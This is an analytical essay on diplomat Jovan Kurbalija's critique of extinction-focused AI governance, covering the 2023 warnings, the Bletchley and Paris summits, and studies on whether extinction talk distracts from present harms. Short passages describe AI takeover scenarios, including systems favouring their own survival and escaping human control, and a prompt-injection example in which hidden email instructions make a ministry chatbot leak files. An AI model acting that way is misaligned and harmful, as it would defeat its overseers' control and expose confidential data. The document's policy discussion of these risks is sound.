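# Jovan Kurbalija on extinction risk in AI governance

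## Who is Jovan Kurbalija, and which warnings was he answering?

Jovan Kurbalija is a former Yugoslav diplomat who has spent more than thirty years teaching other diplomats about the internet and, later, artificial intelligence. He directs DiploFoundation, a non-profit that trains officials in diplomacy and digital policy, and heads the Geneva Internet Platform, a Swiss-backed forum for debate on the same subjects. His part in the argument over AI risk rests mainly on *How can we deal with AI risks?*, an essay of some 600 words from November 2023. In it, he argued that discussion of AI governance had an "oversized focus" on dangers from future systems, chiefly human extinction, and asked whether this was keeping people from seeing existing problems.

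An open letter in March, a one-sentence statement in May and a British summit in November had pushed extinction risk up the political agenda that year. He names only the summit in his essay.

### A career in digital diplomacy

The United Nations' biography of Kurbalija describes him as a former diplomat with a background in international law, diplomacy and information technology, and lists him under Serbia. He served Yugoslavia, according to *Jovan Kurbalija*, an entry in ICANNWiki, a wiki on internet governance. In 1992 he set up a unit at Malta's Mediterranean Academy of Diplomatic Studies to study and teach the use of computers and networks in diplomacy. According to the University of Malta's *About us* page, the academy is a postgraduate school for junior diplomats that began in 1990 with an agreement between Malta and Switzerland. His unit grew into DiploFoundation, usually called Diplo,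 which the two governments established as an independent organisation in 2002.

His work for the UN began with the Working Group on Internet Governance, whose report lists him as a member. He served on it in 2004–2005. From 2006 to 2010 he was special advisor to the chairman of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's standing discussion forum. In 2013–2014 he sat on the high-level committee for NETmundial, an international conference on internet governance in São Paulo. These dates come from *Jovan Kurbalija*, a biography on Digital Watch, which Diplo runs, but they match the UN's biography of him.

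In 2018 Kurbalija took his most senior UN post, running the secretariat of the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation jointly with Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian disarmament ambassador. Secretary-General António Guterres had convened the panel, co-chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, to propose ways for governments, companies and civil society to work together on digital technology. According to the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* page, the panel delivered its report in June 2019, and Guterres drew on it a year later for a "roadmap" that included support for global cooperation on safe and trustworthy AI. Kurbalija had therefore worked on AI in international diplomacy well before ChatGPT brought the technology to wide public attention.

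Two Swiss federal bodies, the foreign ministry and the communications office, started the Geneva Internet Platform in 2014, and Diplo operates it. In Genève internationale's *Interview with Jovan Kurbalija, Director of the DiploFoundation* (2014), Kurbalija said the platform's most pressing job was to help people in Geneva work out "what is going on, who is doing what". He counted more than a hundred venues where people were discussing internet policy, too many for even large governments to follow. He said the founders contributed less than half a million Swiss francs a year and that the platform could not accept money with conditions attached.

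Kurbalija also wrote *An Introduction to Internet Governance*, a textbook now in eleven languages, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Jovan Kurbalija* page. He has taught at the College of Europe and several universities. In a January 2026 webinar on the year ahead, reported in Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026), he forecast that AI would become a commodity.

### What Diplo does, and for whom

Diplo's stated mission is to increase the power of small and developing states to influence their own futures. Most of its work is teaching. Diplo says in Digital Watch's *DiploFoundation* that it has run more than 500 courses since 1994, counting the years before the foundation formally existed, and has trained over 7,500 people from 208 countries and territories. They come from governments, companies, civil society, the media and universities. Subjects include internet governance, cybersecurity and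 AI, and Diplo opened a set of courses dedicated to AI in 2024. It also builds and uses AI tools, including assistants for research and a system that drafts reports of diplomatic meetings for people to check.

One typical event was a one-day workshop on data and digital diplomacy that Diplo held in Geneva in April 2018 with Singapore's mission there, for more than thirty diplomats from small states. Participants came from Bhutan, Djibouti, El Salvador, Fiji, Laos, Paraguay, Austria and Switzerland, among others, according to the Permanent Mission of Singapore's *Singapore and DiploFoundation partner to unlock the potential of Digital Diplomacy* (2018). Five years later, Diplo began a series for the missions of small and developing countries, in which specialists explained how AI, quantum computing and cryptography work to the people who would have to negotiate about them.

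The makeup of this audience may help to explain which risks Kurbalija stresses. Fiji and Paraguay have no leading AI laboratories to inspect, but their workers may lose their jobs to AI and foreign companies hold their citizens' data, and their foreign ministries have little say over either. An official there could reasonably ask why an international meeting on AI should spend its time on a hypothetical superintelligence. Complaints about who sets the agenda are old in Kurbalija's field. He and the other members of the UN working group wrote that fragmented institutions made it hard for developing countries "to have their voices heard".

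Kurbalija does not draw this connection himself. His essay never mentions small and developing states, so the link is a fairly loose inference from his career. Extinction would kill people in Fiji as well as everywhere else, so a diplomat from a small state has as much reason to fear it as anyone.

In the 2014 interview, Kurbalija praised Geneva because its organisations could treat the internet "in a holistic way", considering its technical, legal, economic, security, human rights and development sides at once. He seems to have applied the same thinking to AI in 2023, when he asked governments to deal with AI risks of every kind together and use the regulatory tools they already have. This is also an inference, though here at least the two texts resemble each other.

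### Existential risk, extinction risk and frontier AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in 2002. Under this definition, permanent control of humanity by machines, or by a dictatorship that nobody could remove, would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one. Extinction risk is narrower and covers only the risk that everyone dies.

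Writers on AI often use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably, and Kurbalija does so in a single sentence, where he speaks of "the existential threats, the extinction risks". His image of AI turning "from servant to master" fits the broader term, existential risk, better, because AI could take control of people without killing them. The difference hardly mattered in the politics of 2023, since "extinction" was the key word in the May statement and the one that reached the headlines.

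Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The British government used the phrase to set the scope of its summit. Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown quote its definition in *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*, which covers highly capable models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was at the frontier that spring but is nowhere near it now. People who fear extinction watch the frontier because new abilities tend to appear there first. But a program that screens job applicants can treat people unfairly even if it is far from the frontier, so a meeting about frontier AI will leave out many present harms unless its hosts deliberately include them.

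### The warnings of 2023

The first warning came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), its open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. A few days later, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market.

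The letter does not contain the word "extinction", and its concerns are not only long-term. The signatories ask four questions. Two are about problems that Kurbalija would later class as short-term, namely machines flooding the world with propaganda and the automation of jobs. The other two ask whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The policy demands are just as mixed, and include watermarks to tell real material from synthetic, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

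More than 30,000 people had signed the letter by September, among them Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. No pause followed. The physicist Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he saw as locked in a "race to the bottom".

The second warning was much shorter. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis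 Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included climate scientists, a former UN disarmament chief, a former president of Estonia and the singer Grimes. They came from more than two dozen countries, including India, Pakistan, Brazil and the Philippines. Neither LeCun, who worked at Meta, nor Meta's leaders signed.

The signatories compared the risk of extinction with other threats to whole societies. They did not rank it above the harms AI was already doing, and the organisers made a point of saying so. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they called it "crucial" to address the harms people were already feeling, and their director, Dan Hendrycks, called malicious use and misinformation immediate risks. A week later, in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, they added bias and cyberattacks and backed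 several proposals from researchers who work on present harms. But people mostly shared the sentence itself, which contained none of this. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, shared it and replied that his government was "looking very carefully" at the matter.

Journalists at DW pointed out the same day, in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that the sentence also left out how AI might kill everyone. Bengio had explained his reasoning elsewhere. He expected AI systems to soon pursue goals by acting in the real world, whereas earlier ones had been confined to closed settings such as chess. If a system much more capable than people had a goal that conflicted with human interests, people might be unable to stop it. He described four ways for such a conflict to arise. A malicious person could give a system a harmful goal. A well-meaning person could specify a goal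 badly, so that the system did something nobody wanted. A system could adopt intermediate goals on the way to its assigned one and do far too much harm in the process. Finally, AI systems could come under a kind of evolutionary pressure to favour their own survival. The Center for AI Safety built on that last idea. Natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, and the center held that AI products meet all three conditions. It argued that competing companies will keep the systems that do the most with the least human involvement and give them access to the internet, bank accounts and robots, until people have handed over control without deciding to.

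Kurbalija does not dispute any of these steps. He calls the long-term risks "scary sci-fi stuff" but accepts that they could endanger humanity's survival. He objects to how much of the debate they occupy. Others had objected from the first day. On 30 May, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) observed in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that this was the year extinction risk from AI "went mainstream", and argued that the greatest risks from a technology usually come from the people who control it.

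By the autumn the subject had reached heads of government. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government had said beforehand that the summit would focus on frontier AI but could also cover narrower systems, on the ground that nobody could be sure which kind would be most dangerous. It defined AI safety broadly, as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI. On the opening day 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union (UK government, 2023).

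Kurbalija's essay dates from the following week. He objects that the declaration leans heavily towards long-term risks and calls it "just one example" of a wider habit. He mentions neither the March letter nor the May statement, but he writes that fears of extinction by AI now grip the public as strongly as fears of nuclear war, pandemics or climate disaster. The May statement, signed by Hinton, Altman and others, also compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

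## What does he argue about AI risks, and what does he propose?

In his November 2023 essay, Kurbalija sorts the dangers of AI into "known knowns", "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", terms Donald Rumsfeld made famous in 2002 as US defence secretary. Rumsfeld used them only to describe how much people know, but Kurbalija also treats the known knowns as short-term risks, the known unknowns as mid-term and the unknown unknowns as long-term.

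### Three kinds of risk

His list of short-term risks is the longest, covering job losses, threats to personal data and intellectual property, loss of human agency (people's power to make their own choices), large amounts of fake text, video and sound, misuse of AI in education, and new cybersecurity threats. He thinks most of these are familiar and governments can often deal with them under existing rules, though they will need to work together more. For instance, a data protection authority doesn't need a new AI law to act against a hospital that pastes patients' records into a public chatbot.

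The only mid-term risk he describes is that a few big companies could come to control AI knowledge as they already control people's data. They have the data and the powerful computers, so they could end up "calling the shots in business, our lives, and politics". He compares this to a George Orwell novel and, writing in 2023, thinks the world could get there in 5 to 10 years. He is more specific about remedies here, suggesting that competition authorities could use antitrust law against AI monopolies and that governments could also use data protection and intellectual property law. But he adds that these tools will help only if governments admit the risk exists and decide to address it.

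The long-term risk is that AI escapes human control and threatens humanity's survival. Kurbalija says this is so hard to govern because nobody knows how AI will develop and because the long-term risks interact with the nearer ones. He does not explain how they interact, but if a few companies ran the systems that governments, banks and hospitals depended on, for example, officials would find it much harder to switch off one that had become dangerous.

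Kurbalija thinks long-term risks dominate the debate partly because they are the most dramatic and get heavy media coverage. His only evidence is the Bletchley Declaration, which he says mentions short-term risks "only in passing" and mid-term risks not at all.

Kurbalija argues that the debate about AI risks is lopsided, which could be true even if everyone who signed the extinction statement was sincere. He does not accuse AI companies of spreading fear for gain. Lazar and colleagues had made that charge in May 2023, warning that the industry leaders who signed the statement stood to gain from the rules they were asking for. Kurbalija also does not say that extinction is impossible or unlikely, and he gives no probability.

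### The tools he proposes

Kurbalija wants governments to use "the full spectrum of existing regulatory tools" on all these risks, and he borrows two from climate policy. The first is scenario building, in which planners describe several futures in detail and check how a policy would perform in each, without deciding which is most likely. A competition authority might imagine one future in which three companies own every capable model and another in which good models are free to download, then ask whether its merger rules would work in both.

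The second is the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against serious harm. A well-known version in the 1992 Rio Declaration applies to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage and calls for cost-effective measures. Kurbalija mentions the principle in half a sentence and does not say which version he means or what it would require for AI.

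He ends by saying that governments must keep making trade-offs "with a high level of agility" because so much about AI is unknown. The essay gives no example, but he gave one in a public talk two months later. According to Digital Watch's *AI and Digital Predictions for 2024 report* (2024), he observed that people can misuse open-source models, while proprietary models are not transparent. Diplo's software generated this summary from the recording, and it comes with a warning about accuracy. Anyone can download and adapt an open model, which weakens big companies' control over AI, but nobody can recall it once criminals have a copy. A government that favours openness therefore reduces the mid-term risk he describes but may increase the others. It would have to reconsider that choice as models become more capable.

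He gave more detail on the programme in a January 2025 talk that Digital Watch (2025) transcribed. He divided AI into four levels at which governments could regulate it: hardware, data and knowledge, algorithms, and uses. He preferred to start with uses, on the principle, which he said was as old as Hammurabi's law, that whoever owns an activity should answer for its risks as well as enjoy its gains. If an army attacks with AI-guided drones, it is responsible under the Hague and Geneva Conventions, whatever software the drones run. He was "not very convinced" by rules aimed at algorithms or computing power, and pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a strong model with older chips and far less money than its American rivals. He admitted this view was controversial, since there was "a big industry" around checking algorithms and AI safety.

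Kurbalija does not say what a government should do first. He asks for a comprehensive approach, but a small country's ministry may have two or three people working on AI, who cannot attend to everything. Since he complains that extinction risk gets too much attention, he should also give some idea of how much it ought to get, and he does not. This is forgivable in so short an essay, but he has not settled the question in his later talks either.

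### What he has said since

According to Digital Watch, Kurbalija said in his annual public forecast in January 2024 that the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI rules struck a balance between extinction risks, immediate risks and risks of "exclusivity", meaning that AI development could shut some communities out. He also applied the distraction argument to AI as a whole, saying it was taking up the limited "bandwidth" of diplomats and academics while developing countries needed to work on infrastructure, standards, data protection, cybersecurity and e-commerce. This comes closer than anything in the essay to a complaint on behalf of the countries Diplo serves.

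By January 2025 he was calling the three kinds of risk "existing", "exclusion" and "extinction". He recalled that in May 2023 "we were overwhelmed with the letters signed by leading scientists" saying that AI would destroy humanity. This is a loose description, because the signatories of that month's statement had asked governments to reduce the risk and had not predicted that AI would destroy humanity. He then argued that extinction had been getting less attention since January 2024, when Sam Altman sounded much calmer about it at Davos. He said the Bletchley summit was mainly about extinction, the next one in Korea somewhat less so, and the programme for Paris in February 2025 dealt with development and open source. He said Diplo followed the change by using AI to track mentions of each risk in the media and by analysing policy documents, but he gave no figures. If he was right, the "oversized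 focus" his essay described had disappeared within fourteen months.

In the same talk, he said it had bothered him in 2023 that people were discussing what AI might do "in 40 years time" and forgetting what it might do in the next few years. He still thought "we should think about extinction risk. Why not?" People think about climate change too, he said, but they "cannot be completely obsessed with that".

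He sounded more dismissive in January 2026, when an audience member at his annual webinar asked about superintelligence. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he called the discussion interesting but "not important", and compared it to distracting a crying baby. He was "a bit skeptical" about superintelligence but accepted that it could come, and he said "I don't know" when it came to whether there would be an extinction risk. He wanted people to keep extinction "on the radar" but deal first with what was already happening, such as students who let ChatGPT write their essays and no longer learn to think critically. His main concern had become whether the people who own and develop AI would rule everyone else, which is the mid-term risk in his essay.

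He was nearly as impatient with some of the talk about present harms. In the webinar he said the debate on bias and ethics was "probably inflated" and accused human rights specialists of repeating speeches from three or four years earlier. He wanted them to defend people's knowledge, education and dignity, and even a right to be "humanly imperfect". In this he differs from many critics of extinction talk, who put bias near the top of their list of neglected problems.

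### Near but poorly understood

The weakness of the 2023 scheme is that it treats how distant a risk is and how little people know about it as the same thing. Kurbalija himself gave a good counterexample in the 2026 webinar. He worried about APIs, the connections through which one program uses another, because organisations now link their own software to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and other AI tools in millions of places. Diplo alone had close to 500 such links. He called these connections potential backdoors for attackers, and thought that cutting them all at once would cause a "major collapse" of the digital industry.

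If a foreign ministry connects a chatbot to its inbox and archive to summarise incoming mail, an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that make the chatbot leak confidential files. The ministry's technicians may understand each system well and still not know how many such combinations the ministry has or how much damage one could do. Kurbalija described this danger as "completely under the radar", although it already exists and so belongs with the known knowns on the 2023 scheme, among the "new cybersecurity threats".

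Job losses come first on his list of familiar risks, but they have also been hard to estimate. In January 2025 he said that AI had not so far been replacing jobs. A year later he said that people were losing jobs, though "very often not for AI", and that employers were using AI as an excuse. A labour ministry cannot work out how many people AI will put out of work just because job loss is familiar.

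The scheme's "unknown unknowns" category also fits loss of control over AI badly, because an unknown unknown is a danger nobody has thought of. People have thought about loss of control for decades, and Yoshua Bengio had described several ways it could happen before Kurbalija wrote his essay. Loss of control is a known unknown, since people can describe the danger but not say how likely it is.

One reasonable defence of tying time to knowledge is that forecasts get worse the further ahead they look. Writers in Noema, a magazine of ideas, called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and said the scenario rested on doubtful assumptions about the long-term evolution of technology and society. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that forecasts may be reasonable one year ahead, or even five, but are almost useless for policy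 beyond that. This supports Kurbalija's scheme as a rule of thumb, but it also counts against his own forecast about AI monopolies, which looks 5 to 10 years ahead. And an official who relied on the rule would turn to existing regulations in cases like the ministry's chatbot, where the first step is to find out what is happening.

His later names avoid most of this problem. "Exclusion" and "extinction" describe what could happen to people, without implying when it might happen or how well the risk is understood.

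### Does precaution call for more than he asks?

Kurbalija endorses the precautionary principle, which seems to support stronger action on extinction than his tone suggests. Extinction is as serious and irreversible as a harm can be. Kurbalija stresses how uncertain it is and calls it "sci-fi stuff" for that reason, but on this reading of the principle, uncertainty does not justify waiting.

One reply is that governments have limited resources and should not spend them on risks they cannot quantify. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* makes the point that humans have never gone extinct, so any estimate should start from zero. The post rightly concedes that this is only mild comfort, since no species could have a record of its own extinction. Kurbalija cannot easily use the reply about limited resources, because the precautionary principle exists for risks that people cannot quantify, and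 setting them aside for that reason means giving up the principle.

A better answer for him is that the precautionary principle tells governments not to wait for certainty, but does not tell them to put the worst imaginable harm ahead of all others. The principle also applies to his mid-term risk, since a few companies that controlled most of the world's knowledge might be impossible to dislodge. Precaution against one danger can also make another worse. If governments allowed only a handful of licensed companies to build frontier AI, they might reduce the chance of losing control of it but give those companies the monopoly he fears. A careful government would look first for measures that reduce both dangers. Lazar and colleagues also invoke precaution while refusing to make extinction the priority. Brauner and Chan (2023) take the extinction danger seriously in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*,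 but they too use the comparison with climate change to argue for tackling present and future harms together.

This answer works for the essay, in which Kurbalija asks governments to address every kind of risk. It works less well for his 2026 remarks, because keeping a danger "on the radar" means watching it, while the precautionary principle calls for measures.

His preference for regulating uses of AI raises a similar difficulty. Holding the owner of an activity responsible works well for drones and chatbots, because a court can punish the owner afterwards and deter others, but this would be no help after an extinction. If a system could escape control while its developers were still testing it, a government would have to check it before anyone put it to use. Kurbalija could reply that training a powerful model is itself an activity with an owner, whom the law can require to take precautions.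 That would fit his principle, but it would bring him close to supporting the safety testing that he doubts is worth the effort.

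## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction argument combines three claims: that extinction dominates public debate about AI, that it dominates policy texts, and that governments do less about present harms as a result. In his 2023 essay, Kurbalija asserts that long-term risks "tend to dominate public debates". He also thinks they dominate policy texts, though his only example is the Bletchley Declaration. On the third claim, he only asks whether the focus on future risks is "blinding us" to what is in front of us, and does not answer. Yet most of the argument since 2023 has been about the third claim, because talk of extinction could take up a lot of space without doing any harm.

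### How much of the debate is about extinction?

Talk of extinction draws rather little attention away from present harms, measured by the number of news stories. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), an analysis of AI news coverage worldwide, sorts the risks reported into six groups. Societal risks came first, followed by legal and rights-related risks, risks to people's minds and emotions, and harmful content such as pornographic deepfakes. Existential risks came fifth in most regions, ahead of only environmental risks, and fourth in Europe.

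This counts against Kurbalija's description of long-term risks as "omnipresent in global media". But the number of stories does not measure their influence. One warning signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman got a public reply from a prime minister, while a hundred reports on biased software might get none.

By January 2025 Kurbalija thought extinction was getting less attention. After a year of AI incidents and calls for a slowdown from the companies' own leaders, the topic has returned, and so has the complaint that it distracts from present harms. Lennard (2026) made that complaint in September, in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. In November the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick said the focus on existential risk was "stealing all the attention", according to *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026).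 Mollick thinks people should obviously worry about the apocalypse too, but he wants governments to work out how to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, a position close to Kurbalija's.

### What the Bletchley Declaration covers

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is short enough to check line by line against Kurbalija's three classes.

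| Kurbalija's class | What the signatories wrote about | What they undertook to do |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Risks in housing, employment, health and justice; fairness, bias, privacy and data protection; deceptive content | They welcomed work already under way in other forums |
| Mid-term | Nothing on a few companies controlling AI; a passage on the digital divide | Help developing countries build AI capacity |
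| Long-term | Loss of control over AI that does not follow human intent; "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Joint research, risk-based policies, safety tests, more summits |
| None of the three | Deliberate misuse of frontier AI, especially in biotechnology | The same as for loss of control |

Kurbalija is partly right that short-term risks come up only in passing. The paragraph on present harms is just over 100 words, and the one on frontier AI is about 180. The signatories call the present issues "critically important" and affirm "the necessity and urgency" of addressing them, which is strong language for a passing mention. Two harms on Kurbalija's short-term list, cyberattacks and fake content, also appear in the frontier paragraph. But the signatories say nothing about job losses or intellectual property, and their agenda for future work covers only frontier AI.

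He is right that they do not mention monopolies. The passage on the digital divide comes closest, and it fits "exclusion", his later name for the mid-term class. But it is about countries that lack AI, not companies that own too much of it, which are the subject of his essay.

The declaration does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential", and it has one sentence on catastrophic harm. It is lopsided, but more towards frontier AI, including some present dangers, than towards human extinction.

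The British hosts had chosen this scope deliberately. Michael Frank explained in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that officials had pointed to the G7, the OECD and other bodies already working on the rest of AI governance. Critics did not accept this. Most of the civil society groups in town met at the British Library because they were not on the guest list, and Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked whether it is not "existential for him" when an old man loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

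The discussions at Bletchley were broader than the declaration. According to the chairs' notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), three of the four sessions on risk dealt with frontier dangers: misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. Participants in the session on loss of control accepted that current models posed no existential risk but could not rule it out for future ones. Those in the fourth session, on AI in society, wanted governments to make better use of their existing tools and to clarify how rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI. Kurbalija proposed much the same a week later. In another session, scientists warned about the concentration of power seen on the internet, which Kurbalija treats as the mid-term risk.

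One declaration may not be typical of policy texts. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined how 684 enacted and proposed US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 covered 24 kinds of risk. Security, reliability and governance failures got more attention than most socioeconomic and environmental harms. This partly supports Kurbalija, since job losses are a socioeconomic harm. But insecure and unreliable software, which the documents covered well, is also a present problem, and one of the neglected risks, harm from AI agents interacting with each other, is newer. The sample also excludes general laws that protect people from AI without mentioning it, such as those against discrimination at work.

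In American state governments, enthusiasm about AI seems to draw more attention away from present harms than talk of extinction does. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read all 18 reports that state AI committees had published and found that the reports stressed benefits over risks and usually discussed risks briefly and vaguely.

### What frightening headlines do to other worries

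The best evidence that talk of extinction does not reduce concern about other harms comes from two political scientists in Zurich. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in topic but not in tone. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing different harms, how likely these were within ten years and how big their impact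 would be.

People who read headlines about extinction rated AI as about a quarter of a point more capable of causing a catastrophe, on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms did not reliably fall. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, and that many tests will produce some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they found no such drop in the third and largest experiment. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate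 harm.

The paper's title claims a little more than these results show. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Five headlines in one sitting are also very different from the months of coverage Kurbalija complained about.

The bigger limitation is that participants in the experiments can rate their worry about both extinction and job losses ten out of ten, while a parliamentary committee with four days of hearings left before the summer has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

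Talk of extinction may not even get people's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to involve the public in AI governance, argue that campaigns about existential risk have not mobilised people for long. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

### What happened to laws and funding

The evidence on institutions is older and weaker. In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and leaned towards the side worried about extinction, looked at how work on present harms had fared since that spring. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics had risen. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years, compared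 with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. Grunewald found that only copyright may have lost attention, since people seemed to search for it less when they searched more for existential risk. He thought each piece of evidence weak and warned that foundations might take longer than a few months to change their priorities.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) draws on his analysis, adds California's laws on deepfakes, and concludes that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported". That is a fair verdict on the evidence so far, but it does not show the claim is false. ChatGPT drew more attention to everything about AI in 2023, and work on present harms might have grown even faster without talk of extinction.

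Washington's change in policy after the 2024 election had little to do with extinction. Migineishvili and colleagues write that the Trump administration began dismantling Biden's policies because it saw them as barriers to innovation.

### The case from AlgorithmWatch

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates the effects of automated systems on people, has made the strongest recent case that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on long-term risks and work on present harms could in theory help each other. They think this fails in practice because of how longtermists weigh harms and benefits. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. A longtermist who multiplies even a 1 percent chance of extinction by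 the number of people who might ever live will find that it outweighs any harm to people alive now, and so cannot treat violations of people's rights as comparably important. Loi and colleagues add that the probabilities are only experts' opinions about something that has never happened.

They also trace the funding. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder with roots in the effective altruism movement, had directed $336 million to research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A fellowship it funded placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024.

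The arithmetic shows how a strict longtermist would rank the risks, but few legislators are strict longtermists. The funding is weak evidence as well, because a grant for alignment takes money from work on present harms only if the funder would otherwise have paid for that work. Open Philanthropy also funded work on malaria and farm animal welfare, so the money could easily have gone there instead. The adviser is stronger evidence, because a senator's time is limited, but Loi and colleagues do not identify anything that Heinrich neglected.

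Their colleague Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, goes further and accuses the companies of doing it deliberately. Just as tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, he argues, AI companies talk up future dangers to make present ones look small and to make it seem that only they can control the technology. His best evidence is a change in official language. He finds no mention of societal collapse among the AI risks in American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021. But in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the May extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

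Kayser-Bril then links this speech to her later push to weaken the EU's AI Act, but the dates do not fit well. EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, three months after the speech. The Commission proposed loosening it in November 2025, when extinction was no longer on the summit agenda.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. This is a good answer to the charge of a plot, but it does not settle whether the warnings draw attention away from present harms.

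### Can the same rules serve both?

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues the opposite, that one worry about AI usually strengthens another. Some rules help with both present harms and extinction risk. If a law gives outside auditors access to powerful models, they can check whether a model marks down women's job applications and whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. A duty to report serious incidents would be similarly useful.

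Even critics of extinction talk accept part of this. Noema's writers thought that work on present harms could also reduce long-term risks. Loi and colleagues explain the link by arguing that human rights violations can weaken democracy, and that countries with weak democracies may then fail to cooperate against existential threats.

But the overlap is only partial. An auditor who spends a week testing for biological weapons cannot spend it testing for bias.

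### What changed after Paris

If talk of extinction were the main obstacle to action on present harms, governments should have done more about those harms once they stopped talking about extinction. They largely stopped at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The summit's final statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada's office, does not mention existential risk or loss of control. The signatories' priorities included jobs, the environment, the digital divide and "avoiding market concentration".

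A Diplo essay called this "a triumph of clarity and purpose". The version republished by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, has no byline, but it matches a blog post that CADE's *Paris AI Action Summit shifts focus to innovation, employment, and public good* attributes to Kurbalija. The essay welcomes the line on market concentration as an answer to the mid-term risk in Diplo's scheme. It also emphasizes that the signatories merely "note" earlier voluntary commitments on safety, but doesn't mention that in the same sentence they call the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential" to cooperation on AI safety.

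Some present harms got less attention in Paris than at Bletchley. The Paris signatories did not name bias, privacy or data protection, all of which the Bletchley signatories had named. The new measures in Paris were a platform to support public-interest AI, a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and an observatory for its energy use. These may well be useful, but they do not require any company to change what it does.

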